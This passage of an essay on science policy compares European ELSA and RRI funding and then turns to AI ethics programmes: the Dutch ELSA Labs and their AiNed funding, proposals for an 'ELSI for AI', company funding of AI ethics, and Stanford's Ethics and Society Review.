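Von Schomberg's argument about purpose is stronger. "What is this innovation for?" is a better question than many embedded researchers, such as those in the HEIRS screening study, had been free to ask. But RRI's sponsors often already had an answer. Zwart and colleagues see the emphasis on economic benefit and partnership with industry as RRI's real novelty. The table lists the differences between ELSA and RRI that they describe or expect.

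| | ELSA | RRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Assess science critically and help it fit into society | Make innovation serve competitiveness, jobs and large social problems |
| Usual partners | Scientists in large research programmes | Scientists and companies |
| Scale | Case studies of particular projects | Case studies, plus studies of whole sectors and economies |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, bioethics, social studies of science | The same, plus management and innovation studies |

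These are differences of emphasis, drawn from writings about the two approaches. Some ELSA researchers had worked with companies too. Neither side was neutral, because Zwart's centre stood to lose from the change and von Schomberg worked for the institution promoting it.

If the methods were so similar, the label must have changed for other reasons, and the policy history in *SUPER MoRRI Final Report* (Lindner, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) suggests several. After lost referendums on EU treaties and the fight over genetically modified crops, the Commission wanted citizens to take part in its decisions, including those on science. In 2009 the Lund Declaration, which came out of a conference of more than 300 people from science, government and industry, called on European research to focus on "Grand Challenges" such as climate change and ageing populations. Then the financial crisis made governments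 want growth and jobs from their research budgets. The fear that Europe was falling behind the United States, present in European research policy since the 1960s, lay behind all of this. RRI could appeal to all of these concerns at once, while ELSA, which people associated with genomics and medical ethics, had much less to offer governments worried about jobs.

RRI's broad appeal also meant that people could support it for opposite reasons. Lindner and colleagues describe three idealised arguments for it. The first is that science is a runaway train and RRI could provide switches and perhaps a brake. The second is that the train is going the right way but distrustful citizens are standing on the track, so the task is to "calm down the ungrateful public". The third, which the project favoured, is that science and society are so entangled that they need better ways of working together. The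 second argument is almost by definition about legitimising science, and in this form it also has an economic purpose.

### The Dutch version

In the Netherlands, the change affected what researchers could apply for. As money for the Nijmegen genomics centre ran out, the Dutch research council was running a programme called *Maatschappelijk Verantwoord Innoveren* (MVI), or socially responsible innovation, to fund projects with the private sector. According to Zwart and colleagues, its calls emphasised economic goals and partnerships with companies. The programme was closely linked to a government policy of strengthening the "top sectors" of the Dutch economy. A 2012 call restricted the issues that applicants could study and listed in advance the questions that proposals had to address for each issue, so that applicants could, as Zwart and colleagues put it, "either acquiesce or perish".

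RRI was meant for work such as helping a company design privacy into a product, so philosophers who wanted to do this could get funding more easily. So could scholars of management and innovation, who had been marginal to ELSA. Zwart and colleagues admit that this could make the research more relevant, because a case study of one laboratory reveals little about how an industry changes or who benefits. They also thought that RRI raised large questions that ELSA had tended not to address, above all what kind of economy people want.

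Scholars found it harder to get funding for research that started from their own questions. The genomics initiative had funded stand-alone projects through open calls, but an MVI proposal had to match the council's list. A project would also probably have struggled to find partners if it was likely to conclude that a product should not exist or that a top sector did not deserve its priority. The Dutch study of animal testing, for example, has no obvious company partner.

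ELSA had this problem too, but under MVI, industrial policy rather than scientists set much of the agenda. Zwart and colleagues feared that dependence on companies and policy agendas would silence "rogue" voices. They thought these outsiders might produce the radical innovations Europe wanted.

### How far RRI took hold in Horizon 2020

The research programme allocated nearly €80 billion, so making RRI a priority throughout it was a much bigger ambition than that of any ELSA programme. To find out how much of this ambition reached the projects, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues examined 19 parts of the programme in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* (2020). They read official documents, from general strategy to calls for proposals and evaluation forms, and interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups. They also searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects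 with text-mining software, using 10 to 12 keywords for each of the Commission's six keys.

RRI was prominent in the strategy papers, weaker in the calls, and largely absent from the criteria reviewers used to score proposals. Applicants therefore had little reason to take it seriously. Many people who mentioned RRI did not understand it, or used it as an "empty signifier", which is Novitzky and colleagues' phrase for a term with no definite content. RRI also competed with the Commission's other goals, such as scientific excellence and economic value.

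By mid-2020 the Commission had put €1.88 billion, about 2.4 per cent of the Horizon 2020 budget, into more than 1,100 projects related to RRI. That is about half the share that the American and Dutch genomics programmes reserved for ethics and social research, and it also had to cover matters such as open access and science education. The comparison is rough, because Horizon 2020 was still running and the Commission had not reserved this money for RRI.

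Counting keywords is a crude method, since a team may take ethics seriously without listing it among its objectives, but the finding about the scoring criteria does not depend on keywords. Novitzky and colleagues, whose study was funded by Horizon 2020, blame the way RRI was implemented, not the idea. In a newspaper-style summary, *Needed* (2020), Novitzky asked for RRI to be required in calls, selection and the assessment of results. That would make RRI harder to ignore, though nobody had shown that projects which followed it properly turned out better.

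The Commission had also paid for the MoRRI project to measure RRI across Europe. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compared researchers who had received EU money with similar researchers who had not. More than 3,100 funded researchers responded, and according to Novitzky and colleagues the vast majority were unfamiliar with the concept of RRI. They still knew more about it than the comparison group, did more of the activities it covers, and more often said that they had seen benefits. Of the funded researchers, 43 per cent said that RRI activities had led to new research topics, against 34 per cent of the comparison group. The widest gap among the scientific benefits was in raising funds, at 24 against 11 per cent, so some funded researchers may simply have learnt that these activities help to win grants.

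Peter and colleagues think that EU requirements probably taught researchers some of this, but they also suspect that EU funding attracts people with more applied interests, who are more open to RRI anyway. Response rates were low, at 14 per cent in the first group and 7 per cent in the second, and people who cared about the subject were presumably more likely to respond. The most important obstacle researchers named was their existing workload. Those whose institutions offered dedicated staff or funding for the work did more of it, which suggests that a requirement in a grant agreement has little effect by itself.

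Responsible Research and Innovation was supposed to involve companies, but the results for industry were poor. In a survey of about 2,700 manufacturers in six countries, roughly 15 per cent considered social and environmental impact when they assessed their own performance. Fewer than 10 per cent were active in more than one of the areas that MoRRI counted as responsible innovation. The active firms were more innovative and productive, but Peter and colleagues attributed the productivity advantage mainly to other differences between the firms.

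A successor project, SUPER MoRRI, ran from 2019 to 2023 and surveyed 4,180 researchers in 45 countries. Lindner and colleagues report that about two-thirds had worked with each of several kinds of non-academic partner in at least a few recent projects, although the published figure is based on only 122 responses. If it is roughly right, many researchers were practising parts of RRI, whether or not they knew the term.

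### Losing the budget line

The EU had run a dedicated funding line for science and society since 2003, under slightly different names. In Horizon 2020 it was called Science with and for Society and was a major source of money for RRI research. Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has no such line. Ryan and Blok note that calls for RRI research are now often part of technical calls on new technologies.

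In 2013, the Commission's expert group had described a similar way of promoting RRI, with no new money but a requirement that every EU programme apply RRI criteria to the research it funded. Horizon Europe dropped the separate funding after Horizon 2020 had largely failed to put the criteria in place. Ethicists can still join a technical consortium, much as embedded ELSI researchers do in the United States, but they have lost the main European source of grants for their own projects. The Norwegian researchers had feared a similar outcome in Oslo.

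Lindner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for RRI's decline. One is that the fear of falling behind other economies remained the strongest motive in European research policy and displaced other motives. The other is that RRI's supporters failed to connect it with the Grand Challenges, which would have been easier if the six keys had included sustainability and justice. Both explanations are plausible, and the first is awkward for anyone who had promoted RRI as good for competitiveness, because a funder who wants ethics for its economic benefits will drop it when something else seems to help the economy more.

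RRI continues, though its label has changed again. A newer EU project, REINFORCING, is building a central source of expertise on what it calls "open and responsible research and innovation". In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion programme for 2028 to 2034, with a pillar for collaborative research called "Competitiveness and Society" and close ties to a new European Competitiveness Fund. If Horizon 2020 is any guide, the place of ethics and social research in that programme will depend more on whether reviewers have to score proposals on them than on the pillar's title.

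## What have AI funders taken from ELSA?

The Dutch ELSA Labs are the closest descendants in AI of the genomics programmes. Each lab is a consortium of researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in one area of use, such as healthcare or the news media. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), which represents more than 400 organisations, promoted the idea. Its *Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI* repeats two criticisms of the earlier programmes, that ELSA researchers can become "handmaidens" of new technologies and that funders too often added them to finished plans to gain legitimacy. The National Growth Fund, a government fund that promotes long-term economic growth, would pay for many of the labs. They would therefore depend on industrial policy, as Dutch researchers had under the socially responsible innovation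 programme.

### Labels and grants

The coalition, NL AIC, gives consortia a label, but says it has no role in deciding who gets a grant. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) makes that decision. Many labs have had only the label. Wang and Blok's slide presentation, *Ethics of AI in Practice*, counted 17 labs, of which five had research council grants and one had money from a government department. Ryan and Blok (2025), in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, describe an investment in 30 labs, each with about €2.2 million and 20 researchers over five years, and expect some 600 researchers by 2027. That total seems to assume that all 30 have full grants. NL AIC's own plan was smaller. It expected two further calls to add ten funded labs to the first five.

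The first five labs started in 2022 and shared €10.9 million, or about €2.2 million each, for work on defence, public safety, media, food and health. AiNed, the coalition's Growth Fund programme, pays for the later ones. Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare* reports four awards from one AiNed call, including a Radboud lab on clinical decision support and a lab led by the University of Amsterdam. Groningen won a grant for a manufacturing lab in March 2025. In January 2026 the University of Twente announced a lab on energy, and EWUU (2026), an alliance of universities around Utrecht, Eindhoven and Wageningen, announced one on medical AI. At least ten labs have therefore received substantial grants.

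AiNed's purpose is to increase the use of AI and investment in it. The Growth Fund's advisory committee, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds (2022), put the programme's total at €204.5 million, some of it conditional on progress. When AiNed's managers applied for the conditional part, they said that the labs and two other activities needed less money than planned, and asked to spend €15 million on new projects to apply AI. The committee's *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024) rejected those projects as poorly justified. AiNed's total fell to €189 million, and the labs got €8 million.

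The fund had already set aside around €10 million for the labs, so their share comes to about €18 million, or 9.5 per cent of the reduced budget. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that AiNed offered €6.8 million in 2024. Using that figure instead of the early allocation lowers the share to about 8 per cent. Both percentages are well above the 5 per cent that the Netherlands Genomics Initiative spent on ELSA, but AiNed is a much smaller programme. Adding the first five labs, whose money came from elsewhere, brings the total to between €26 million and €29 million, close to the €25 million spent in the genomics years, before adjusting for inflation.

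However, nobody fixed the labs' share in advance. The second instalment depended on performance indicators, and the committee judged it by what it would add to the country's long-term earning capacity. Genomics researchers had not needed to make that economic case, because money was set aside for them. The committee also noticed that the labs' plans seemed to concentrate on the law, and asked AiNed not to neglect ethical and social questions. The labs cannot expect another instalment from a new round, because politicians redirected the Nationaal Groeifonds' remaining money in 2024 and the fund no longer holds rounds.

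AiNed has also changed whose questions the labs study. Public bodies supplied the questions for the first five labs, but at least half of the next group had to work on questions from companies developing AI for the market, according to Holland High Tech's *Announcement of NGF Call for Proposals* (2023). The 2024 call required every project to show a clear economic impact. The University of Groningen's lab has thirteen industrial partners, and the university describes the societal problem behind it as "the slow adoption of AI in the Dutch manufacturing sector". Researchers can do useful work on that problem, since a firm may be avoiding a harmless system only because the law is confusing. But they will find it awkward to conclude that a factory should not adopt a system, because slow adoption is the problem their project is meant to solve.

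### How a lab works

In 2023 Ryan and Blok warned that the labs were about to repeat work that RRI researchers had already done. They found it strange that the new programme did not refer to the RRI literature, and feared that it would produce more bureaucracy and another set of frameworks. They overstated the omission, since the coalition's position paper, which they cite, has a section on RRI and calls it the dominant framework, although it mostly discusses whether the labels ELSA and RRI differ. Ryan and Blok came from RRI research, so they had an interest in its survival. They were also well placed to act on their warning, because Blok leads the Wageningen lab on food systems and Ryan belongs to its team.

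By the second edition of NL AIC's *Magazine ELSA Labs*, in 2024, Blok was describing RRI as especially useful to the labs, both for anticipating and reflecting on the effects of AI and for its practical assessment tools. *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* (Wang, Blok and Van Hilten, 2025) builds a method partly on RRI. It argues that some other approaches to responsible AI translate ethical concerns into design practice but can overlook who has power over whom, while others are good at getting people to discuss such matters but rarely change the design. A lab is supposed to hold those discussions and use them in the design.

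The Wageningen lab shows roughly how this works. The researchers choose an AI application, such as a system that advises on animal health, and recruit people from government, civil society, universities and industry, a combination innovation scholars call the "quadruple helix". For a farming application, the group could include the farmer who will use the system, its developers, municipal officials and an environmental group. Together they identify the ethical, legal and social aspects, design or redesign the system to try out ways of addressing them, and repeat the process as they learn more.

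One Wageningen project is a "smart tray" that weighs food during a meal and uses a camera to analyse how a person eats. One doctoral student works on the engineering while another studies the ethics. Guido Camps, who leads the project, said that their concerns about privacy and consent could affect whether the tray stores its data locally, in the cloud or not at all. An ethicist embedded in the project can influence a decision like this while it is still easy to change. The decision also concerns consent and privacy, the subjects that critics said ELSI had narrowed to.

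At a conference in Wageningen in June 2024, researchers from the ELSA labs discussed the labs' tendency to concentrate on single applications and neglect broader concerns, such as the market power of large technology companies and the loss of skills among workers. *Elsa labs as method to study AI-based systems* (Wang and Blok, 2026) therefore proposes studying AI at three levels, from the individual system up to the wider structures around it.

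The higher levels are much harder to act on. The tray's designers can move its data out of the cloud, but they can do little about the companies that own the cloud. Bringing all the groups together to talk may not help either. The coalition acknowledges in its own paper that AiNed's approach treats AI as a fairly neutral resource for competing groups, and that critics object because those groups have unequal access and influence. Ryan and Blok looked for guidance on economics in the ELSA literature and found only 16 relevant articles, ten of which did not mention economics. They want researchers to study costs, markets and industry within the existing approach, but they oppose adding economics as a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and society because they think this would contradict the purpose of ELSA.

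### Advising the armed forces

The Defence lab has a more difficult relationship with its partners than most labs do. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives the lab's aim as an "independent and consultative ecosystem" for the responsible use of military AI. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, coordinates the lab, and Leiden's lawyers and researchers from Delft University of Technology take part. The team works partly at military sites, including the Defence Helicopter Command in Gilze-Rijen.

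The lab studies which military AI systems are acceptable and under what circumstances. In principle, its researchers can conclude that the armed forces should not use a system, which gives them more freedom than the ethics team in the HEIRS screening study had. Their grant also came from the research council, which gives them some distance from the military. But they need the armed forces for access, and the lab's stated goals include "enhancing military capabilities". According to NL AIC, the Ministry of Defence was also one of five ministries that initiated the call for a later project linking the labs.

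The researchers adapt existing design methods to particular cases, such as semi-autonomous robots and the use of AI against disinformation. One of these methods is value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values at stake and build them into the technology. The team also studies what soldiers and the public think of military AI. It has found that no single method suits every stage of a military operation, and is working on how to turn a legal rule into a design requirement and then into doctrine and training. Its publications include a guide to design methods and a model for introducing an autonomous device in line with the laws of war. One of its researchers also published a draft methodology on a blog of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, and acknowledged that the draft was far from complete.

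All of this could help a ministry that wants to use AI lawfully, but it provides little evidence about the lab's independence. The best evidence would be a public record of the lab's advice against a system the armed forces wanted, and of their response.

### What the labs have produced

Other labs report similar kinds of results. Two researchers from the Amsterdam media lab observed and interviewed staff at the BBC, ran three workshops there, and wrote two internal reports on transparency and decision-making about AI. The Northern Netherlands health lab is developing an online tool to guide people through the ethical and legal issues, and takes part in a travelling science programme that reaches 25,000 pupils a year. Wageningen University & Research's *Responsible data and AI in agri-food* describes an "ELSA Scan" for finding the risks and opportunities of AI in farming and food. Organisations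 can now order the scan through a European testing service's catalogue.

The genomics centre in Nijmegen left a similar mix of advice, teaching and public dialogue. As with genomics, it is easier to count the tools than to find a product that changed because of them. *Navigating many voices* (2025), by researchers at the Poverty and Debt lab, says that ELSA, RRI and similar frameworks have had "limited uptake" and discusses the difficulties of applying their own version. The first five labs also share a project to generalise their results and write a blueprint of the method (UMCG, *Network project 'Generating impact with ELSA labs' honoured by NWO*). A blueprint will make the labs easier to copy, but showing that they improve AI systems would require comparing systems developed with and without a lab.

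### An ELSI programme for AI

In the United States, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science policy office for part of 2022, has proposed returning to the original model. Her article *An ELSI for AI*, published in *Science* in September 2025, is based on four principles: integrated ethics research, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. The history of genomics gives good reason for sustained funding, since the American set-aside survived every dispute over it. The case for integration is weaker, because the ethics research in HEIRS was thoroughly integrated and yet the funder had written its questions in advance.

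Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science and language at the University of Nottingham, responded that AI differs from genomics because private companies control it, it develops faster, and its mathematics is opaque.

An AI company can release a product to the public before an ethics researcher has finished recruiting staff. Genomics had the opposite problem, because its treatments were slow to arrive. The Dutch labs have already had to deal with the speed of AI. ChatGPT appeared during the media lab's first year, and the researchers had to turn much of their attention to it. They could do so because they had kept their agenda flexible. A funding call that listed its questions in advance would not have allowed this. Funders are even slower than researchers. Holland High Tech expected an AiNed call to open in early 2023, but Groningen did not hear about its grant until March 2025.

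A researcher working alongside AI developers can learn only so much from them, because the people who train a large neural network often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. A geneticist, by contrast, could explain what a carrier test for cystic fibrosis measured. Still, researchers can answer many ELSA questions without understanding the network's internal calculations, including where the training data came from, who will use the system and who could lose work because of it.

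Private control is the most serious of Nerlich's objections. The American set-aside worked because Congress supplied the genome project's money. A similar rule for AI would cover publicly funded research, but companies pay for most of the development of the most capable models. Public funding also gave ELSI researchers a reason to be included in the project, whereas a company can refuse them access. Governments could make ethics research a condition of public contracts or of permission to sell a model, but that would mean regulating companies, which is politically much harder than dividing up a science budget.

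### When companies pay

Companies could fund the research themselves, and in the Netherlands they already pay for some of it. The University of Twente lists a telecoms company, an electricity grid operator and a fibre-network company among the partners in its energy lab. The research council supplies €1.7 million of the lab's €3.7 million budget, and co-funders supply the rest. In Wageningen, the public grant pays for the lab's main cases, and private money pays for additional "mirror cases", including software that interprets facial expressions. Keeping a publicly funded core is sensible because it lets researchers study questions that no company would choose to fund.

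The effect of company money on AI ethics is as hard to show as the effect of genome money on ELSI was. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. This shows how common the dependence is, but not whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

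Evidence of interference is more direct for ethics researchers whom a company employs. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had wanted the paper withdrawn or the names of Google's employees removed from it. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said the company had fired her. One case cannot show how companies usually behave, but the dispute resembles the one between Francis Collins and the ELSI Working Group, in which the funder also objected to a publication. The Working Group, however, was dealing with a public agency, which Congress could question about its decisions.

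### Withholding the grant

Stanford University has tried a different design, which withholds grant money until researchers have completed an ethics review. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues describe it in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The Ethics and Society Review considers risks to people outside the study, whereas ordinary research ethics boards consider risks to participants. Applicants to a participating grant programme state in writing how their project could harm society, or groups within it, and how they will address this. A panel of academics from several disciplines responds, and may ask for changes or further discussion.

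In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The issues it raised most often were harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse of the research, and whose data the researchers would use. Everyone who answered a survey afterwards was willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project.

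The survey measured the researchers' opinions of the review, so it cannot show that their projects became less harmful. Judging by the confidence intervals, only about 26 people answered, and they may have been the ones who liked the review best. They were also reporting on a panel they might face again. Finding out whether the review works would require following the projects for several years, checking whether the researchers kept their promises, and comparing the projects with similar ones that had no review.

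The design still avoids some of ELSA's problems. The panel does not need to be embedded in a project or win the scientists' goodwill, and it intervenes before they have spent the money. It is also cheap, because academics read short statements and are not paid for five years of research. Without that research, the panel has to rely on what its members and the applicants already know about the risks. It also has no power over anyone who does not need the grant, including a company that trains its models with its own money.
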